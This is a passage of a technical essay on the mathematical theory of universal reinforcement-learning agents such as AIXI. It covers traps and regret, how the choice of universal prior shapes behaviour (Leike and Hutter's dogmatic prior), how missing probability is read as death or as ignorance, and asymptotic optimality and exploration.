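and therefore the regret in each environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight. The weight is fixed and positive, so the regret vanishes in every member of the class.

Dividing by the prior weight can make this guarantee very slow to take effect. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million under the universal prior. The Bayesian regret must therefore fall below about one ten-millionth to guarantee a regret below 0.1 in that environment.

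In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves an equivalent theorem for an agent that lives for m steps and does not discount. He calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. If any policy is self-optimising over a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The existence of a self-optimising policy is a necessary condition, and Hutter's only other assumption about the environments is realizability. He notes that the theorem concerns a series of policies, one for each lifespan, rather than a single policy that improves with age.

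Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. He calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one. To show that a self-optimising policy exists, he describes a crude one. In a lifespan of m steps, it acts at random for the first m^(2/3), estimates from the results how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. If the lifespan is one million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1% of the total. Errors in the estimates shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so they also reduce the average reward by about 1%, up to constants that depend on the environment.

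Those constants can be very large. Suppose an environment has 20 states in a row and two actions, one leading to the next state and the other back to the first. An agent acting at random gets from the first state to the last without a setback about once in 500,000 attempts. The crude policy serves only to prove that the class is learnable. The theorem then extends the guarantee to the Bayes-optimal policy, which does not have to explore in this way. If the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal policy's guaranteed rate of improvement is the same as the crude policy's, up to a constant.

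The random phase is acceptable because in these environments the agent can return from every state that matters. A learner choosing at random between the two doors would go through the wrong one half the time.

Hutter also proves a discounted version, which measures value from the present onwards. For ergodic Markov decision processes, it requires the effective horizon to grow without limit as the agent ages. Weights of 1/k² at step k satisfy this, but geometric discounting with a fixed γ does not. An agent with γ = 0.9 is as impatient after a million steps as at the start, so exploration never becomes a negligible part of the future it cares about. The definition of learnability does use geometric discounting, but it lets γ approach 1, so it also requires patience to grow without bound.

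### When is a loss permanent?

The definition of a trap also depends on patience. Kosoy considers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and writes Q(s, a, γ) for the best value the agent can still get after taking action a in state s. As γ approaches 1, Q approaches a limit, Q⁰(s, a). An action avoids traps if no other action available in that state has a higher Q⁰. Any action with a lower limit reduces the long-term value the agent can get.

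An action can avoid traps by this definition and still be a poor choice. A ten-step detour reduces value by at most 1 − γ^10, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Kosoy therefore defines a smaller set, the Blackwell-optimal actions, which are the best choices for every γ sufficiently close to 1.

The definition also distinguishes traps from other irreversible changes. Burning rocket fuel is irreversible, but it is not a trap if no other use of the fuel would have been better in the long run. The heat death of the universe is not a trap either, because it happens whatever the agent does.

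For a fixed γ, the boundary between traps and other mistakes is not sharp, and Kosoy then calls an action a trap if it loses a substantial fraction of the value. Suppose a mistake earns nothing for 1,000 steps before the agent recovers. With γ = 0.99999 the agent loses about 1% of the attainable value, but with γ = 0.99 it loses practically all of it, so the mistake is very much like a trap. Kosoy calls such mistakes quasi-traps. They matter even where everything is reversible, because the usual regret bounds depend on how long the worst recovery takes.

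A common way to avoid the problem is to divide the agent's life into episodes. In some versions, the environment returns to its initial state after each episode. In others it does not, but the theorist compares the learner with a policy that takes over only at the start of the current episode and inherits whatever happened before. Kosoy points out that falling into a trap is then no longer a serious failure, because in every later episode the comparison policy starts in the trap too. A learner can therefore have low regret after destroying nearly everything it could have attained. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship, where a simulation cannot reproduce every danger in advance, and instead lets the agent pass some decisions to an outside advisor.

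### The cost of computing the best gamble

If a class is unlearnable and no help is available, no learner can achieve low regret in every environment in the class. The obvious alternative is to compare the learner with the Bayes-optimal policy instead of with someone who knows the environment. At the two doors with p = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy takes door A. Its expected loss is 0.1 relative to someone who knows the environment, and zero relative to the best policy available without that knowledge. This standard makes sense for any prior, and Kosoy regards approximating Bayes-optimality as the only obvious requirement when there are traps. A policy that meets the standard does well on average over the agent's beliefs, but may do badly in the actual environment.

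Even this standard can take too much computation to meet. When there are no traps, posterior sampling comes close to it for patient agents. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs, and draws again. This takes a manageable amount of computation if the hypotheses are an explicit list of small Markov decision processes. With traps, posterior sampling fails badly. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.05 recommends a fatal action, and nothing the agent sees before taking that action changes the weight. The agent then has a 64% chance of taking the action within 20 draws.

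Kosoy asked whether some other efficient method could do better, and in general the answer is no. With traps, finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states, actions and hypotheses. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

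The following example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent must set n switches in turn, each to on or off. Each hypothesis is a list of settings, such as "switch 2 on, or switch 5 off". If a hypothesis is true, an exit opens as soon as the agent makes any setting on its list, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the agent sets all n switches without opening the exit, it receives 0 forever. All hypotheses have equal weight.

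Until an exit opens, the agent sees only that nothing has happened, so its plan is a fixed setting for each switch. If the agent is patient, a plan's value is close to the fraction of lists it satisfies, where a plan satisfies a list if the list contains at least one of the plan's settings. With two switches and the three lists "1 on or 2 on", "1 off" and "2 off", no plan satisfies all three lists, and the best plans satisfy two. With 50 switches there are about 10^15 plans, and deciding whether any of them satisfies every list is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

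Accepting a nearly optimal plan does not remove the difficulty. If there are N hypotheses, a plan that fails under even one has a value of at most 1 − 1/N. A method whose plans were always less than 1/N below the best value would therefore find a perfect plan whenever one existed. The hardness result that Kosoy reports has an accuracy limit of the same form, and it holds even if every environment is deterministic.

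This example depends on failure being permanent. If failure sent the agent back to the first switch, the agent could set every switch to on and, if that failed, set them all to off. Under every hypothesis, one of these two attempts would succeed.

The switches also illustrate another of Kosoy's points, that even determining whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. In this example, the hypotheses form a learnable class exactly when some plan satisfies all the lists. Checking in advance whether an agent can learn safely may be as hard as finding the best policy.

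Kosoy responds by looking for special kinds of prior that a computer can check efficiently. In one proposal, every hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, including at least one Blackwell-optimal action in each state. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. As its observations rule out more hypotheses, more actions may become certainly safe, and the agent can then take those too. In the two-door example, looking is safe under both hypotheses, and the result shows which door is safe. If the agent couldn't look, it would have no certainly safe action and the method would fail, but a computer can detect this beforehand.

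### Dividing a prior into what is learnable and what is not

An unlearnable prior may still contain much that the agent can learn. Kosoy proposes to isolate this part by changing what counts as a hypothesis. The Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy is

Σ w(ν) · V*(ν) − V*(ξ)

The second term depends only on the mixture ξ, but the first depends on how we divide ξ into separate hypotheses, which we can do in many ways.

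In the two-door example with p = 1/2, if the hypotheses are "door A is good" and "door B is good", the first term is 1, the second is 1/2, and the regret is 1/2. But we can also describe the mixture as a single environment in which a hidden coin toss decides which door is good. Knowing this environment does not reveal the result of the toss, so its best value is 1/2 and the regret is 0. The agent's predictions and actions are the same under either description.

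The method becomes useful when the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. Suppose the good door leads to a room with two levers, one of which always pays 1 and the other 0, and all four combinations of door and lever are equally likely. If we treat them as four hypotheses, the regret stays near 1/2 because of the doors. If we group them into "the left lever pays" and "the right lever pays", and let the hidden coin determine which door is good, the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The agent can learn which lever pays, and we can ask how many observations it needs, but finding the good door remains a matter of luck.

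This lets theorists study learning in environments with traps, which are unlearnable under the original definition. It does not make the agent safer, because the agent still goes through the wrong door half the time. Under the new description, this is bad luck and does not count as regret. So whether an environment contains a trap that matters for regret depends partly on which uncertainties we attribute to the agent's ignorance and which to chance.

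### Do people avoid traps by learning or by reasoning?

People live among countless fatal possibilities, and humanity has survived so far. Kosoy discussed the reason with Jessica Taylor, another researcher on AI alignment. Kosoy had suggested that our environment might simply be favourable. One person or a small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, so human history roughly resembles learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. (Kosoy added that this explanation is not encouraging about the risks from AI.)

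Taylor answered that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. People aren't born with the science needed to recognise such dangers, and no one could discover it alone in a lifetime. Nor can people test theories of deterrence by starting nuclear wars. She also objected to posterior sampling because an agent that gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial might start one whenever it drew that hypothesis.

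Kosoy replied that "learning" in this theory means only that the environment is initially unknown, and that the limits apply to any algorithm, including one that reasons. Kosoy noted that governments acted on CFCs only after some of the damage had become apparent, so the case is weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. Kosoy then described two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, and asked what assumption would rule out such a situation.

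Taylor would not exclude it. She preferred to stop requiring good results in every environment and to use an agent more like AIXI, with a fixed prior that suits our world. Evolution could have found such a prior by trying many. Kosoy objected that this made the success of intelligence look like a coincidence, and Taylor agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our universe needs an explanation. She suggested that such a prior might exist because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and die out, and small things often behave like large ones, so people can study a danger on a small scale first.

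Kosoy is right about the mathematics, because the two-door proof uses only the probability q, however the learner arrived at it. Reasoning helps if the agent has premises connecting a danger to something it has already observed, and those premises must come from earlier evidence or from the prior. Taylor's list is an attempt to identify which premises our world supports. Kosoy proposed a related condition, that people can safely explore each new layer of reality once they have studied the previous ones, but conceded that it might amount to little more than assuming the prior is learnable.

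## How far does the prior decide which actions look safe?

Taylor's answer relies on a prior that happens to suit our world. The universal prior's weights depend on the choice of universal machine, in effect a programming language, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. Almost any language works for forecasting, but the choice can determine which untried actions look harmless to an agent, and experience may never correct that judgment.

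### What a change of machine costs

Suppose we switch from one universal machine, U, to another, U′. Because U′ is universal, it can run U's programs with a compiler that translates them. If the compiler is c bits long, switching adds at most c bits to any environment's complexity, so each environment keeps at least 2^(−c) of its former prior weight. This property is called invariance. A forecaster of a deterministic sequence makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) mistakes, where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and the switch raises this limit by at most c. With a 100-bit compiler, the limit rises by at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence.

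Leike and Hutter show in their paper on bad universal priors that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. If switching universal machines shortens one hypothesis by ten bits relative to its rival, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of about 1,000. A forecaster's data soon outweigh this change if the two hypotheses make different predictions. But if they differ only about an action that the agent avoids, the agent's data never change the odds.

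A difference of much less than ten bits can change a decision. The agent choosing between a safe 1/2 per step and an irrevocable gamble refused the gamble with a belief of 0.4 and accepted it with a belief of 0.6. The odds differ by a factor of 2.25, or just over one bit. Switching between two ordinary programming languages could easily shift the odds by that much.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main construction makes the agent follow any computable policy π we like. They call it the dogmatic prior, because the agent sticks to π as if to an ideology. It starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν, with two rules:

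- As long as all the agent's actions have agreed with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that departs from π, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step forever.

This environment belongs to AIXI's class. A program can approximate ξ from below, and since π is computable, a program can also check whether the agent has followed it. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number of our choice:

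ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight.

Now suppose the agent follows π for a while. Every percept it receives has the same probability under ν and under ξ, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. After any such history, the posterior weight of ν is

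(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1 / (1 + ε)

For ε = 0.01 this is 0.990, after one step or after a million. The old mixture keeps the remaining 0.0099.

To decide on its next action, the agent compares two values. If it keeps to π, then ν and ξ predict the same rewards, and its value is V(π, ξ, h). If it deviates, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1 per step, so the value is at most

0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

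The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Suppose that π earns 0.02 per step in the true environment and that another policy would earn 0.9. On-policy convergence guarantees that the agent learns the value of π correctly, but the agent keeps following π because it values any deviation at less than 0.01.

The agent will deviate from π only if it expects a very low return from following π. If it expects 0.005, deviating can be worthwhile only if the expected return from deviating under the old mixture exceeds 0.505. A single deviation would be enough to test ν, because ν allows only blank percepts with reward 0 after a deviation, and any other percept would permanently rule ν out. The agent's planning takes this possibility into account, but with a 99% probability of permanent zero reward, the expected loss from the test is too high.

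Nothing in the construction requires π to be cautious. For the robot at the footbridge, one universal prior can threaten ruin for crossing and another can threaten ruin for staying. With the first prior the robot never crosses. With the second it crosses immediately, without tapping the planks, even if the bridge is rotten. Both robots reason correctly from their priors, and neither has any evidence for the threat it acts on. (A designer could also add a punishing hypothesis deliberately, to keep an agent close to a policy that people trust.)

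The dogmatic prior is only slightly worse than the original for prediction. The dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with a compiler of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Adopting this prior therefore raises the limit on a forecaster's mistakes by about seven, but an agent that adopts it may lose almost all the value it could have had.

Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable prior makes AIXI's value in every environment, computable or not, differ from that of π by less than any chosen amount. The proof uses discounting. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of that length, and after each one π has positive expected value under the old mixture. If we choose ε below the smallest of these values, the agent copies π for 459 steps whatever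 happens, and the remaining steps can change its value by at most about 0.01. If the agent ignores everything after a fixed lifetime, this works for every deterministic policy, computable or not, because a finite table can list all the actions that matter.

The damage extends to otherwise easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly and 0 for each wrong guess, and that π gets only every third bit right. A patient agent with this dogma averages 1/3 per bit, whereas random guessing averages 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, because it learns when π is about to guess wrong, and on those steps the zero reward it expects for deviating is no worse than what it would earn by following π. In a bandit problem, the same kind of prior can keep a patient agent on any arm with a positive average reward.

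A dogmatic prior can cause the problem without incomputability and in a class much smaller than AIXI's, but only if the class contains environments that can punish a deviation permanently. Leike and Hutter name one exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with an effective horizon that grows without limit. No environment in that class can punish a deviation permanently, so the prior cannot make the agent expect such a punishment.

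### The indifference prior

A second construction makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine reads the first m bits of its program as a list of switches, one for each step. If a step's switch is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the original machine.

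The universal prior corresponds to feeding the machine random bits, so each switch is a fair coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses, the original machine receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Past steps provide no information about the next switch. The agent can learn a great deal about the world but cannot influence what happens, so every policy has the same value and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

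This machine is more contrived than the dogmatic one. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its compiler for the original machine's programs takes m bits. If we extend the agent's life without changing the machine, the machine passes the later actions through unaltered and the result no longer holds. A 1,000-step lifetime requires a 1,000-bit distortion, whereas the dogma above requires 7 bits.

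### Measuring intelligence with a universal prior

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that an agent's intelligence is its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They defined it as the agent's value in all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ), summed over all ν in M

AIXI has the highest score by definition if the test uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI. If the machines differ, its score can be almost anything.

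We can make AIXI fail a test by looking up its first action and adding an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to 1 forever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture a weight of 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

We can also keep the test fixed and change the agent. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, because a program can store what a reward-minimising agent would do in its first few hundred steps. AIXI with such a policy as its dogma scores almost as badly. If we change the test's universal prior instead, we can give any computable policy, even one that does nothing, nearly the highest score that any policy can reach.

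*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this dependence could be desirable, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. If chess environments had the shortest programs on the chosen machine, the score would measure intelligence at chess. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a family of tests, but it doesn't help a designer who needs one prior for an agent that will act in the world.

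The same paper recommends machines that satisfy a symmetry condition, under which an agent and its counterpart with reward and punishment exchanged receive opposite scores. This removes some bias, because each threat of punishment is matched by an equally weighted promise of reward, but it does not exclude dogmas. For example, an environment might punish deviation forever if the agent's total reward so far is positive, and reward deviation forever if the total is negative. Exchanging reward and punishment leaves this rule unchanged, so a symmetric prior can give it a large weight, and an agent with a positive total will then conform.

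A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever machine defines its prior, therefore does not remove the problem of choosing a prior.

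Every policy π is Pareto optimal across the class of computable environments, meaning that no rival policy dominates it. A rival must choose differently from π after some history. In one environment, that history occurs first, and the agent then receives reward 1 forever if it takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Even a robot that always drives off the cliff is Pareto optimal, since in some computable world only driving off the cliff is rewarded.

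Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI is still the best agent by its own prior, but an agent that never tests its dogmatic beliefs is also the best by its own prior.

### Can we choose a better prior?

The obvious response is to look for a natural machine, one without built-in threats. Leike and Hutter describe an unsuccessful attempt by Markus Müller in 2010. He considered a random process that moves from machine to machine, favoring moves that need a shorter compiler. If the process settled into a stable distribution, each machine's probability could measure how natural it is, but Müller found that no stable distribution exists.

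We could instead require short compilers in both directions between our machine and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The requirement may well also admit simple dogmas such as "always do nothing", though it would exclude elaborate ones. By their figures, the compiler for the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits in one direction. In the other, its length is roughly the combined complexity of the reference machine, π and ε, so a simple policy adds little.

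In practice, one might base the prior on an ordinary, unmodified programming language. A threat then needs extra code, so the threatening environment starts with less weight than the environment it copies. Similar code would promise a reward for the same deviation, so threats and promises should roughly cancel. A strong dogma is therefore unlikely, though this is an expectation about typical languages, not a theorem. Smaller disagreements remain, such as the single-bit difference that decided the gamble on the irrevocable action.

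Others doubt that there is a correct prior. They see the prior as part of the agent's specification, much like its rewards. The mathematics gives this view some support, because a policy's value at the agent's first step is the sum over environments ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν). Doubling an environment's weight therefore has the same effect on the agent's plan as doubling all the rewards in it, and somebody who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether it considers an environment probable or cares about it a lot. On this view, an agent with a dogmatic prior makes no error by its own standard, and we call it stupid because our prior is different. But its designers still have to pick a prior for it, and they will judge its actions by their own prior.

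A third response is to correct the prior with training data. Before the agent acts alone, an operator could override its controls and force it to try many different actions. In the dogmatic example, one forced deviation removes the threat completely if it is followed by any percept other than a blank with reward 0, and the agent then continues with the original mixture. With enough such training, many different priors should lead to similar beliefs, though a worse prior needs more training.

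But the operator can force only actions that are safe to try, so somebody must already know which actions are safe. Training also doesn't test predictions of punishment or reward after it ends. The dogmatic construction works just as well for an environment that punishes deviations only after the first million steps. Such a rule need not be complex, since "one million" has a short description. A prior could also put a large weight on the hypothesis that destroying the Sun brings great rewards, which no operator would let the agent test.

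How much training helps therefore still depends on the prior, which has to link the safe trials to the dangerous actions left out of training.

### Hypotheses on which experience ends

The agent's prior also contains assumptions about its own end. AIXI's class includes environments that may stop returning percepts. In such an environment, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is

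L(ν, h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e

Mathematicians call an incomplete distribution of this kind a semimeasure. It arises when a program produces percepts for a while and then computes forever without producing another. The mixture includes such programs, so its probabilities also sum to less than 1. Anyone using the theory has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

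The probabilities that a universal prior assigns to the next percept can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so the interaction stops if none arrives. The paper proves that this is equivalent to adding a death state in which the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step forever. Futures without percepts contribute nothing to the expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both versions, and the theory implicitly gives death a reward of 0.

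This matters when we shift all the rewards by a constant. Normally we can subtract 1 from every reward without affecting the agent's choices, because the value of every policy falls by 1. If the agent can die, the subtraction applies only while it is alive. Let D be the discounted share of time that the agent expects to spend alive under a policy. The policy's value then changes from V to V − D, so a policy under which the agent expects to die sooner loses less value.

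Suppose the agent can carry on safely for a reward of 0.6 per step, end its experience at once, or accept a 50% risk of immediate death in return for 0.9 per step if it survives.

| Option | Value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on safely | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Accept the 50% risk | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| End at once | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction reverses the order. Death was the worst outcome and has become the best, although the environment and the agent's beliefs are the same as before. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. (Non-negative rewards do not rule out gambling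 with death. At a 30% risk, the gamble in our example would be worth 0.63, more than the safe 0.6.)

They suggest that the choice of reward scale could be a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a serious design problem. The result also shows that the agent's caution is fragile, because it depends on a convention that designers usually treat as harmless.

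An agent that keeps surviving grows more confident that its environment is safe, even if it is not. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: a risky environment, in which every step carries a 1% chance of death, and a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 460 steps, the odds have fallen to about 1 to 100, even if the risky hypothesis is true. The agent never updates towards the risky hypothesis, because the only evidence for it would be the agent's own death, after which it cannot learn.

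Realizability doesn't prevent a surviving agent from being misled about the risk. Ville's inequality allows up to a 2% chance that the true hypothesis falls to a fiftieth of its prior weight. The agent in the risky environment has a 1% chance of surviving 460 steps, and if it does, its belief in the truth has fallen to about a fiftieth of its prior weight. That 1% is within the 2% bound, but every agent that survives that long has been misled. Martin and colleagues prove that, when the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death goes to zero along the path it follows, however large the true risk is.

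This confidence need not extend to other actions. In one of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its belief about the cliff stays at its prior value. The agent becomes overconfident about the risks it takes repeatedly but relies on the prior for those it avoids.

### Ignorance instead of death

When a program stops producing predictions, it leaves some probability unassigned, which is not necessarily the chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose to read this missing probability as ignorance, and say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. If a hypothesis accounts for only 70% of the probability after some history, it leaves open how to divide the other 30% among the possible continuations, so it represents a set of complete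 probability distributions, one for each way of dividing it.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing a policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for incomplete probabilities. In this setting, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. The agent therefore values a policy as if the missing probability went to the worst possible continuation.

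If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This is the same as the death state, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings then give every policy the same value. The readings give different values if we subtract 1 from every reward. On the worst-case reading, the worst continuation is then −1 forever, so ending at once is worth −1 and the 50% gamble is worth −0.55, while carrying on is still worth −0.4. All the values have fallen by 1 and their order is unchanged, so on this reading changing the reward scale does not make the agent suicidal.

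The worst-case rule can also make the agent bolder when the lowest reward it considers possible is above 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 2. Each time the agent takes the action with reward 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the death reading, which counts all rewards after the end as 0, always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3 and always taking the safe one has a value of 1. On the ignorance reading, the worst-case rule assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the end, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. This raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

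Wyeth and Hutter find a technical advantage in their reading. If the utilities are non-negative and a program can approximate them from below, it can also approximate the resulting values from below. On the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. They add that this advantage does not improve on the known result that near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable. They also acknowledge a philosophical gap in their account, since being ignorant of what follows is not in itself a reason to expect the worst.

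They also mention an option that goes back to Solomonoff. The agent could ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It would then not need to assign a value to missing experience, but its calculations would also leave out the danger. In the table above, the gamble with a 50% risk of death would be worth 0.9, and the agent would prefer it to the safe option, worth 0.6.

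## Which agents become optimal in the long run?

No agent can achieve low regret in every environment, because no learner can reliably choose the better of two unmarked doors. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard. It requires that, whatever the agent has done so far, it eventually acts about as well as any agent could from its present situation. AIXI doesn't meet even this standard, but several agents that explore more do.

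### Three versions of the definition

Suppose policy π has produced the history h in the true environment μ. The gap at that point is

gap(h) = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

where V*(μ, h) is the highest value that any policy could still attain after h. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if its gap vanishes in every environment of the class. There are several ways to make "vanishes" precise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, work mainly with a version "in mean":

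- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the gap goes to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of all the gaps up to step n goes to zero as n grows.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap at step t goes to zero as t grows. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is the same as saying that large gaps become improbable.

A strongly optimal policy also meets the other two standards. Neither of those implies the other, and both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Suppose that an agent's gap is zero except at certain steps, when it is 1/2:

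| Steps with a large gap | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | No | Yes | No |
| Step t with probability 1/t, independently | No | Yes | Yes |
| All steps from 2^k up to 2^(k+1), with probability 1/k for each k | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, bad stretches become rarer but never stop. Each one lasts as long as all the time before it, so the average gap keeps returning to at least 1/4.

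An agent can have low regret without being strongly optimal or optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues consider two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and an agent that pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps, its regret is only 20 units of reward. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so the gap does not converge to zero.

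Conversely, an agent can be asymptotically optimal and have the largest possible regret. A learner that takes the wrong one of the two doors earns 0 forever, but no policy could earn more from there, so its gap is zero from the second step on. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the two-door class, including one that always takes door A. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this defect and think it is unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

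### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and returned to the question in 2013. According to Lattimore and Hutter, his proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no other Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior does better in this class.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that we can work by hand. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards under hypothesis νᵢ, and always 0 under ν∞. Counting steps from 0, the prior gives weight 1/2 to ν∞ and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each νᵢ, and γ is 0.9.

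At step 0, the risky action pays only under ν₀, which has weight 1/4. If the agent tries it once, and keeps taking it only if it pays, the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores.

Now suppose that the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out ν₀ to ν₁₀₀. The remaining νᵢ had a total prior weight of 1/204, so the belief that the action never pays is now

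(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/204) = 102/103

Another attempt, at any later step, wastes a step if ν∞ is true and can bring a value of at most 1 otherwise. It is therefore worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries the action again.

The same bound is exactly 0.5 after a failure at step 8, and no actual attempt reaches 0.5. So a single failure at step 8 or later ends the exploration, and the agent makes at most nine unsuccessful attempts. If the risky action starts to yield reward only after the last of these, the agent receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. Its gap stays at 1/2, so the agent is not optimal even in the weak sense.

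This example involves no trap and no dogmatic prior. The true environment belongs to the class, and a failed attempt wastes one step. But ν₁₀₀₀, for example, has a prior weight of only about one in two million, and an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to keep giving up reward for such an improbable gain. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given how dangerous exploration can be.

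Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising whenever any policy is. In the discounted form of the theorem, a self-optimising policy's value must approach the best possible after every history, including histories that another agent's actions produced. No policy does this for all computable environments, so the theorem is consistent with the Bayes-optimal policy failing to be asymptotically optimal where other policies succeed. Asymptotic optimality concerns only the histories that the agent itself produces, and an agent can make sure that those contain enough experiments.

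### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter ask how much any agent can achieve in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so their negative results formally concern policies that do not randomise. They prove that no such policy is strongly optimal if the discount weights are computable.

A version of their argument uses γ = 0.9 and an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. Three downs in a row limit the agent's value to 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, when 0.5 is available. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never again chooses "down" three times in a row. A second environment is identical except that three downs in a row after step T unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never unlocks this reward,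 so its value is at most 1/2, whereas unlocking it would give a value of at least 0.9³, or about 0.73. A program can store the number T, so the second environment belongs to the class.

Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step n, the policy also has probability 1/n of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps.

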